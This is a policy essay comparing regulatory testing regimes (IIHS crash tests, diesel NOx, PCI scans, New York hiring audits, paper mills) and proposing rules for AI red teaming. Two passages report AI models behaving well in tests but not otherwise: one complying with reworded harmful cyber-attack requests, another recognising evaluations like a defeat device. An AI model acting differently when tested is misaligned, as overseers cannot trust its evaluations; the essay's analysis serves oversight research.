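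When engineers took off the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had different structures on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still gave way much more on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side. The institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. This was reasonable, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger, but more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

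The engineers also ran an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs. Both, including the RAV4, did well. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that carmakers sell many models worldwide, and that countries where the driver sits on the right run the older test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the newer test, so carmakers had no reason to make both sides equally strong for it.

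For AI, this suggests that several regulators with different lists can protect people better than any one of them. A developer selling the same model in China and Europe would have to deal with both lists. However, putting a different filter on a chatbot in each country costs much less than building a different car body, so AI developers could more easily limit each improvement to the market that requires it.

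Four of the seven SUVs were clearly weaker on the side that nobody tested, which often appeals to people who believe that regulatory minimums become ceilings. The results don't show whether the test made passenger protection worse, because IIHS compared the two sides of each car and not each car with an earlier version. If the RAV4's passenger side was just as weak before 2012, the test helped drivers without harming passengers. Toyota would then be like company C, which tested for nothing until a rule listed what to test. To find crowding out, the engineers would have had to crash older RAV4s on the passenger side and get a better result.

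The institute started rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in tests published that April. The two groups of seven may have contained different models, so the improvement from one in seven to five in seven is only a rough measure. Still, it suggests that carmakers already knew how to protect passengers but didn't do so until the ratings gave them a reason.

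### Diesel engines in the laboratory and on the road

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases linked to childhood asthma, and European law limits how much of them a car may emit per kilometre. For years, carmakers had to meet the limit only in a laboratory, on a fixed cycle of speeds that they knew in advance. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (ICCT, 2014) reported average NOx emissions of about seven times the limit under the Euro 6 standard, which was then new. A few cars emitted far less than the rest, so the technology for cleaner diesels already existed.

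That study covered only 15 vehicles, according to Zemo Partnership's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times*. A later ICCT white paper compiled results for 541 diesel cars, most of them tested with similar instruments. The road figures in milligrams below are the white paper's averages multiplied by the limits.

| Standard | Legal limit (mg/km) | Average on the road | Multiple of the limit |
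|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 180 | about 740 | 4.1 |
| Euro 6 | 80 | 360 | 4.5 |

Relative to the limits, the newer cars were slightly worse than the older ones. But their actual emissions were about half as high, nearly as large a cut as the law required. Other engine improvements may explain part of the fall. Even so, a rule that companies comply with only in the laboratory can still benefit people, which the last column alone doesn't show.

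The averages also hide large differences between companies' cars. A few Euro 6 models apparently met the limit on the road, but many others did not. Some emitted less than the limit, while others emitted 12 times as much. Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* describes tests of 39 Euro 6 diesels, whose emissions ranged from one to 22 times the limit.

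Regulation seems to account for much of the problem. Just Auto's *Cars emit more NOx than trucks and buses* reports that modern diesel cars emitted more than twice as much NOx as modern trucks and buses, and that the ICCT attributed this largely to differences in how the law regulates them. The trucks' lower emissions suggest that engineers were able to make diesel exhaust cleaner.

Some carmakers probably also broke the law by using defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls outside official tests. In ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars*, 40% to 75% of tests and vehicle averages showed "extreme" emissions, usually meaning more than three or four times the limit. The ICCT says such emissions indicate that a prohibited defeat device is "almost certainly present". Smaller excesses could come from engineers merely tuning the engine for the known laboratory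 conditions.

The diesel case differs from the untested side of an SUV because NOx was already a listed harm, so adding more pollutants to the list would not have helped. Carmakers controlled NOx in the test but not on the road. The AI equivalent is a model that refuses a harmful request from the question bank but agrees to a similar one when it is worded differently or comes up during a longer task, much as GLM-5.2 did with cyber-attacks.

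The comparison with defeat devices is weaker. Somebody has to design a defeat device, but the AI models that recognise tests may have learned to do so without anyone at the company intending it. An inspector who found a defeat device would have good evidence of cheating, whereas an inspector who found that a model behaves better in tests would still have to work out why.

### Merchants who choose their own scanner

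Companies that handle payment cards have to follow the PCI Data Security Standard, which the card industry wrote. Approved security firms scan merchants' websites for vulnerabilities. Merchants choose which firm to use, so they may pick the one most likely to pass them.

Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, reported complaints that some merchants wanted only to get certified as cheaply and easily as possible. Jeremiah Grossman, who founded one of the 135 approved scanning firms, told eWEEK that "the entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities". Some customers wanted to argue about how serious a flaw was because they needed to pass, and his firm sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them.

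This old anecdote comes from someone who sold scans and had a reason to present competitors as careless. But anyone who pays for their own examination has an incentive to choose a lenient examiner. China's standard lets an AI provider hire the agency that assesses it, and New York employers hire the firms that audit their hiring software. A strict written minimum does little if companies can choose an assessor who interprets it leniently.

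*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) measures how well the card industry's standard works in practice. The researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 vulnerabilities on and off, and used it to examine the scanners and the certification process. Because they knew which flaws the shop had, they could tell whether a scanner that found nothing had missed something, which ordinary inspection of a real website can't establish.

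All 35 vulnerabilities in BuggyCart relate to the standard, so it can test whether certified shops are safe from the dangers the standard lists. An AI version would also have to include unlisted flaws to show whether the standard acts as a ceiling on what testing finds. A scanner that misses an unlisted flaw may still be doing everything the standard requires, whereas missing a listed flaw shows only that the scanner works badly.

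### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most similar of these cases to AI red teaming because it requires tests of software that scores or screens job applicants. Since July 2023, employers who use such software have needed an independent auditor to check it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also post a summary online and notify applicants.

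The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women pass a screening, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

Few employers published hiring audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

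Nobody can tell from the outside whether the roughly 95% of these employers with missing audits were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean an employer ignored the law, has no such tool, or has decided its tool is exempt.

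Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that other employers had commissioned an audit but not published it. Wright and colleagues suggest that the employers' lawyers may have advised this. A bad result can help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines, which total at most $547,500 a year at the highest daily rate. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios employers had published were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short of that. Employers with good results were probably more willing to publish them.

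*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, while the earlier one counts individual ratios, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The earlier study had about 30 ratios per report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of those reports would contain at least one such ratio.

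The same collection is the best evidence in any of these industries that published testing follows a list set by law. Nearly every audit gave results only for the categories the law requires, which leave out age and disability. Yet the federal employment regulator's first settlement over bias in hiring algorithms, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An employer could have audited that software under Local Law 144 without checking age.

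It is unclear whether the list narrowed testing. Employers may have tested for age bias privately, and probably few published bias audits of any kind before the law. The list could have set the limits of new testing without reducing existing testing.

Some of the audits barely tested the hiring tool. The law allows auditors to use made-up data if an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. In some of these, auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores will show little bias between large groups of applicants, even if the real tool is heavily biased.

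Auditors described some wider benefits. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and experts, several of whom also sold help with data governance, ethics training or preparation for other laws. One said the audits had led clients to think about responsible use of AI more generally. This looks like spillover, but the evidence comes from people with services to sell, and a company can provide extensive ethics training without testing for age bias. The published audits ranged from tables of ratios alone to much broader assessments of how an employer managed its software.

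Enforcement was weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but a December 2025 state audit found that 75% of test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

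This may soon change. The department accepted most of the state's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes more money and staff, a new research division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. Stronger enforcement would help show whether the legal list limits what employers report. It would look more like a limit if many more employers posted audits but still reported only sex and race, and less like one if they also began to report on age and disability.

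The rules on advanced AI partly avoid this problem, because companies that train enormous models have less room to claim that the rules don't apply to them. But the European Code lets developers judge which unnamed risks are systemic, so an outsider who sees no tests for such a risk will have the same difficulty as the students who found no audit.

### Paper mills that stayed far below their limits

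Permits under the American Clean Water Act limit how much of certain pollutants a factory may discharge. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) studied 14 years of monthly records from 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states. On average, the mills discharged about 30% of the suspended solids their permits allowed and less than 40% of the permitted organic waste, which uses up the oxygen in water. About 1% of mills broke a limit in an average month.

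The mills' response to fines is better evidence of the law's effect than low discharges alone, since the limits may have been lax. After a state fined one mill, other mills in that state reduced their discharges, and most of the response came from mills already well below their limits. Fines were rare and fairly small, with 39 for these pollutants in the whole period, averaging about $32,700.

States that issued fines had two to four times as many violations per mill as states that didn't, presumably because regulators issue fines where there are violations. Only comparing states might have led someone to conclude that fines cause pollution, so it was important to follow the same mills over time.

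Shimshack and Ward give two reasons why a mill might clean up more than the law requires. One is that discharges are unpredictable, because mills treat waste with microorganisms and the process is sensitive to temperature, acidity and other conditions. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what they were allowed.

An invented example shows how large a safety margin this can create. Suppose a mill's monthly discharge is normally distributed around its target, with a standard deviation of 20% of the limit. To keep the chance of a violation at 1% a month, the mill's managers have to aim for about 53% of the limit. If a fine at a nearby mill makes them want to reduce that chance to 0.1%, they have to aim for about 38%.

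The same reasoning applies to a pass mark for AI, but the margin above the minimum may be much smaller. If testers drew 1,000 questions from a very large bank, a model that gives acceptable answers 90% of the time would pass China's 90% mark about half the time. At 92%, it would pass about 99% of the time, so a cautious provider needs only two extra percentage points. If a regulator asked 100 questions, the provider would need about 95% to have the same chance of passing. Larger samples measure a model more accurately, but they also let a provider aim closer to the minimum.

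The other reason is that mills can't always treat pollutants separately. The biological treatment that removes organic waste also removes solids, so a mill that reduces one pollutant to stay within its limit will often end up further below the limit for the other. Shimshack and Ward found that mills' response to enforcement for one pollutant depended partly on their risk of breaking the limit for the other.

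These results contradict the idea that organisations naturally stop at a required score. They provide much less evidence about unlisted harms, which are the main subject of the ceiling claim, because permits covered both pollutants in the study. The treatment may also have removed substances that no permit mentioned, but the study did not measure them.

### When a minimum works as a floor

These five cases differ in many ways and are too few to isolate one cause, but they suggest which features of a rule to examine.

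| Case | What the test observes | Does fixing the tested problem fix others? | Enforcement | Can buyers see the quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-overlap crash test | One known crash on one side | Only if the carmaker strengthens both sides | None by law; published ratings | Yes, for the tested side |
| Diesel cars | A known laboratory cycle | Not if controls weaken on the road | Mainly in the laboratory until 2017 | Hardly |
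| Payment cards | A scan by a firm the merchant chooses | Depends on the flaw | Merchants can look for a lenient scanner | Hardly |
| Local Law 144 | A yearly audit, sometimes with made-up data | Not necessarily | No known action by mid-2025 | Rarely |
| Paper mills | Actual discharges every month | Often, for pollutants treated together | Rare fines, with inspections | Hardly |

Whether companies know the test in advance matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the mills knew their limits exactly. Those limits applied to everything the mills discharged, so there was no test day to prepare for. Mills reported their own figures, but inspectors took samples, and managers who lied could go to prison. A carmaker, by contrast, could meet its limit in the laboratory and still pollute on the road. China's pass marks for AI, which apply to questions the provider wrote, are closer to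 the diesel test.

It also helps if the tested and untested problems share a cause and one fix deals with both. A mill had little choice but to fix both, while a carmaker could fix only the tested problem by putting thicker steel on one side of the car. AI developers are probably somewhere in between. Training a model to notice that a user intends to hurt someone might prevent harms nobody had listed, while a filter for particular words will catch only those words. China's standard encourages both approaches.

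The clearest difference between the mills and New York's employers is that the mills faced credible enforcement. It took only a few fines to make them careful. The Chinese e-commerce engineer whose company aimed to be second least compliant described conditions more like those in New York. But enforcement improves whatever the regulator measures. If European officials had inspected laboratory tests twice as often, carmakers might have produced even better laboratory results while their cars polluted just as much on the road.

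When buyers can see quality, as Ronnen's model assumes, they can do some of a regulator's work. IIHS could not fine carmakers, but they still redesigned 97 vehicles. However, the crash ratings covered only the driver's side, which was the side most carmakers improved. Public attention isn't essential either, since few paper buyers know what the mill discharged into the river. For AI, a well-known score would probably get companies to work hard on the harms it covers, but it would tell a buyer comparing two chatbots nothing about the harms it left out.

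## Ways of writing the rule so that testing goes further

Regulators can change what they measure, who does the testing and what happens to a company that finds a harm. Some changes would only make the tests for listed harms more reliable, while others might lead developers to look beyond the list.

### A pass mark for each harm

China's standard scores the answers on all 31 risks together, so a model can fail nine of them completely and still usually pass. If the standard required a score of 90% on each risk, a model that failed any one completely would not pass.

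The drawback is that each risk then needs its own large sample. Suppose testers ask 20 questions about each risk and allow two bad answers. A model that gives acceptable answers only 80% of the time on a risk would pass that risk about one time in five. Good models could also fail the test. A model that gives acceptable answers 95% of the time on every risk would pass any single risk 92% of the time, but all 31 only about 9% of the time.

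The table shows the chance of passing one risk under three possible rules.

| True rate of acceptable answers | 90% mark, 20 questions | 90% mark, 300 questions | 70% mark, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 68% | 55% | over 99% |
| 80% | 21% | under 1% | 91% |
| 50% | under 1% | under 1% | 6% |

Asking 300 questions about each risk works well but requires judging 9,300 answers instead of 1,000. At a minute each, that is about four weeks' work for one person, which a large developer can easily afford. Writing 300 genuinely different questions about each risk is harder than judging the answers.

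A smaller test could keep the 90% pass mark overall and add a 70% pass mark for each risk, with 20 questions per risk, for a total of 620 questions. It would hardly ever reject a model that does well on every risk, and it would have a 94% chance of catching a model that fails half the questions on one risk. It would miss many weaker failures, but it would stop a provider from ignoring a risk entirely.

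### Questions the developer has not seen

Separate marks don't help if the provider trains its model on the test questions. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the list of harms but writing its own questions and keeping them secret.

Interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest another reason for doing so. When a company's defenders know the categories of attack in advance, they strengthen the system against those patterns, and testers who use the same categories find less. New questions help testers tell whether the defenders have fixed the underlying harm or only blocked familiar wording.

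Secret test questions become known as they are used, though. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 questions and draws 1,000 at random for each assessment, and the developer keeps a record of them. After seven assessments, the developer has seen more than half the bank. The regulator therefore has to keep paying people to write new questions.

The timing of tests matters too. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, point out that inspectors can check with an occasional visit whether a food company has installed refrigeration. To check that it keeps surfaces clean, they may have to be there almost constantly, because the company may clean only when they come. Behaviour trained into a model is more like the refrigeration, while a filter that engineers can switch on in an afternoon is more like the cleaning, because they might switch it on only for a test. Regulators should therefore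 also test the public service through ordinary accounts, without announcing when.

Secret tests could include a few harms that no rule names. It would be unfair to fine a company for failing a test on a harm it had no duty to consider, but the regulator could send the company the results and use them to update the list of named harms.

### Prescribing the test or the search

A rule can also require developers to search for unlisted harms and document the search, as the European Code partly does. Whether this works better than prescribing tests is an old dispute in other areas of regulation.

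Coglianese and Lazer write that regulators can prescribe equipment or methods, set results that companies must reach, or make each company study its own hazards and plan how to control them. They call the last approach management-based regulation. In their view, setting results works when the government can measure those results cheaply, and prescribing methods works when companies are alike and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, companies know much more than the regulator, and the case for making them do the planning is strong.

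Unlisted AI harms fit that description well. Products differ, models change within months, and a regulator can't measure a harm that nobody has described. But for a listed harm such as age discrimination, a regulator can write test questions and count the bad answers. Such a test is easier to enforce than a duty to plan, and it lets outsiders compare companies.

A regulator can require a safety plan and also set a pass mark. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat companies to plan against contamination, and it also sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they covered contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model could similarly object that a pass mark holds it responsible for faults already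 in the model.

The food safety planning rule HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) gives some idea of what a duty to search might involve. A company checks every stage of production for what could go wrong. It chooses the points where it can control each hazard, sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and records what it did when a reading exceeded the limit. An AI developer could similarly check every stage from training data to finished product, and record which harms it considered, who suggested them, how it searched, and why it ruled any out.

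Early enforcement of HACCP was disappointing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates fish processing, inspected each processor only once a year. In about half of those inspections, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still didn't comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials at its two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans.

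Massachusetts tried a gentler rule, which required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But a factory often saves money by using fewer chemicals, whereas a developer that finds age bias in its model may gain nothing by fixing it. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance* also warns that such strategies will not always change companies' performance much.

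AI regulators would have fewer companies to oversee. The federal workplace rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities, while the European Code should cover about 15 companies at most. With so few, the AI Office could read every search record and approve search plans in advance, as Canada does for fish processors. It would need staff who can recognise a poor plan, which the meat inspectors mostly couldn't do.

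The duty to search is harder to word. Massachusetts asked companies for a "good faith and reasonable effort", and an inspector would struggle to dispute a company's claim to have made one. Federal rules on chemical accidents name eight subjects that a plant's written instructions must cover, but that much detail would turn a duty to search back into a fixed list.

One compromise is for the rule to set how much time developers spend looking for unlisted harms, but not which harms they look for. For example, it could require a developer to spend a fifth of its testing hours this way, and an inspector could check the timesheets. The developer could still waste those hours, so the regulator might occasionally give the developer's testers a model with planted flaws and see how many they find.

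### When finding a harm is expensive

Companies have a reason not to search if they must fix whatever they find. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a company deciding whether to study its own operations. The study has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to the company, and a 10% chance of revealing one that helps only the public but that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million on. Before counting the cost of the study itself, the company would gain $100,000 on average without the regulator but lose $100,000 on average with it.

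If the study costs $50,000, the company will do it only if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than $150,000. The regulator could instead reduce the $2 million. At $400,000, the company would gain slightly from the study and would do it voluntarily.

One way to reduce that cost is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Colorado's 2024 law on AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters included one for red teaming. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Statutes* (2024) gave a defence to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation as a result of adversarial testing, so running a test without fixing the problem did not protect it. Rice (2026) explains in *SB 189* that the company also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

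Colorado has since dropped this defence. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old law was not due to take effect until June 2026, so no company is likely to have used the defence.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, if the attorney general considers a fix possible. This provision expires at the start of 2030 and doesn't protect a company that knowingly broke the law. A red-team report could be evidence that the company knew.

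The new law may even discourage testing. According to Rice, developers must tell the businesses that use their systems only about known risks, whereas the 2024 law also covered foreseeable ones. A developer that never tests for age bias therefore has no known age bias to disclose. The American privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Developers can still be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws, which gives them some reason to test.

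Texas has a safe harbour that seems more generous than Colorado's old defence because it doesn't require the company to fix anything. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, a court cannot find a company liable if the company discovers its violation through "adversarial testing or red-team testing". Read literally, this would protect a company that found a violation and ignored it, although a court might not accept that reading.

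The clause probably gives companies little protection, because most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent and red teaming mainly finds harms that nobody intended. If a hiring model marks down older applicants by accident, its developer hasn't broken this act, under which unequal results alone don't prove an intent to discriminate. The state also can't collect penalties for a system that nobody has deployed, so the clause adds little protection for tests before release. It covers only actions by the state under this act, so it wouldn't stop a rejected applicant from suing under another law.

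A more useful safe harbour would cover accidental harms, set a deadline for fixing them, and apply only if the company found the problem before anyone complained. Companies will still be afraid to create test records if injured people can use them in court, but barring the records may deprive some people of the evidence they need for compensation. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using a test report to prove that a company knew about a harm, but let them prove the harm itself in other ways.

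### A different attack for each bank

European banking rules already require red teaming without a fixed list of attacks. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), significant institutions must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) runs these tests under TIBER-EU, a framework it published in 2018 and later updated to match the act's technical standards, as announced in its *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025).

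The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) describes the tests as "controlled, bespoke" and "intelligence-led". After a preparation phase, threat intelligence specialists work out who might attack the particular bank and how, and testers turn the results into scenarios. A red team then uses them to attack the bank's live systems. Secrecy matters because staff who know when an attack is coming will be unusually alert. In the closing phase, the bank works out what it can learn from the test.

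The rule sets how often banks must do threat-led penetration testing and the minimum length of each test. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, on the website DORA TLPT, gives the minimum as 12 weeks of active attacks, followed by four weeks for the red team's report. Another ten weeks cover the defenders' report and joint exercises between the two sides. The whole exercise takes far longer than the 20 business days in the European AI Code's example.

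Tailored scenarios address two causes of narrow testing. Companies can prepare for a known test, and a single list of tests fits different products poorly. A similar rule for AI would require outsiders to study who uses a product and what could go wrong for them. A homework helper for children would then be tested differently from an agent that writes code.

The banks' scenarios vary, but they all involve an attacker breaking into the bank's systems, so a bank could complete a test without anyone asking whether its lending software discriminates by age. An AI version would have to include harms from ordinary use as well as from attacks.

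Tailored tests are also slow, demanding and hard to compare. Testing every three years would be far too infrequent for AI models that developers replace within months. The ECB expects testing based on the act's technical standards alone to be challenging, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*. The guidance covers how to run the tests but doesn't address whether they make banks harder to attack.

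### Outside testers

Outsiders are less likely than a developer's own staff to share its assumptions, and they have no product launch to protect. Regulators in other fields have used outsiders to make up for a shortage of inspectors. Massachusetts required a state-authorised planner to certify each company's plan for toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency experimented with private auditors, including insurers' engineers. Coglianese and Lazer add that even voluntary audits can help a regulator decide which companies to inspect, because those that decline are probably riskier.

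Auditors whose clients can replace them have a reason to be lenient, as the scanning firms for payment cards did. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay for the audit with a fee on developers. The auditor would then have less to lose by reporting bad news.

Good testers also need access to the model without its filters, and legal protection. A developer can close the account of someone whose prompts look like an attack, or threaten to sue them. The law could protect people who test in good faith, report what they find to the developer and the regulator, and wait a set period before publishing. It could also override confidentiality agreements that prevent testers from reporting a harm to the regulator. But wider access means more opportunities for misuse, so regulators would have to vet people testing for biological weapons risks much more carefully than people testing for age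 bias.

### Incident reports that update the list

Regulators can also add to the list from reports of actual harm. This would keep the list more current, but only if companies have to report harms that aren't already on it. New York's law requires reports of critical safety incidents, so a chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline is unlikely to appear in them. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to tell the attorney general when they discovered algorithmic discrimination, but its replacement dropped that duty. Texas requires an online complaint form for consumers, but the form is for violations of the state's AI law.

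A form for reporting any AI harm would attract many trivial complaints, and the regulator would have to pay people to read them. The form would also miss harms that victims don't notice, such as bias in hiring, or can't trace to their source. Coglianese and Lazer note that contaminated food is difficult to trace to a particular plant.

A regulator could first require developers to search for a newly reported harm, and set a pass mark only once testers had agreed on how to measure it. Setting a pass mark for every reported harm would force developers to keep changing their tests.

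### Bringing in users before launch

Incident reports usually arrive after someone has been hurt. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development and involving users early, while the design is still easy to change. Their interviews suggest that testers often know little about the people they are meant to protect. One described vulnerable users only as "teenagers whose psychological status can be impacted", and another mentioned only "consumers" of the company's shopping platform.

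Ren and colleagues want testers to involve both vulnerable and malicious users. A teenager might notice that a chatbot encourages unhealthy dieting in language that adult testers would overlook, while a fraudster might see a use for it that its designers never imagined. One team in the study had already invited hostile users to take part. Ren and colleagues also suggest bringing in members of the public, who are often freer to speak up than the company's employees.

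Singh and colleagues make a related complaint that public red-teaming events let people test only systems that companies have already built. By then, participants can object to an answer but have little influence over whether the product should exist or whom it should serve.

Neither study tested whether early involvement finds more harms. It is plausible, especially since in Google's comparison of red-teaming data, the subjects users flagged most often barely appeared in the organised exercises. But a small group of users will also have blind spots, and the product may change so much before launch that testers have to repeat the work.

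Testing may also harm the people involved. Most companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered testers no formal psychological support, and in one team managers gradually moved the work of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that user research would add to testers' already heavy burden. The same material could hurt users recruited because they are vulnerable. A rule that requires companies to involve these users should also require companies to pay them, limit what they have to see, and let them stop at any time without losing their pay.
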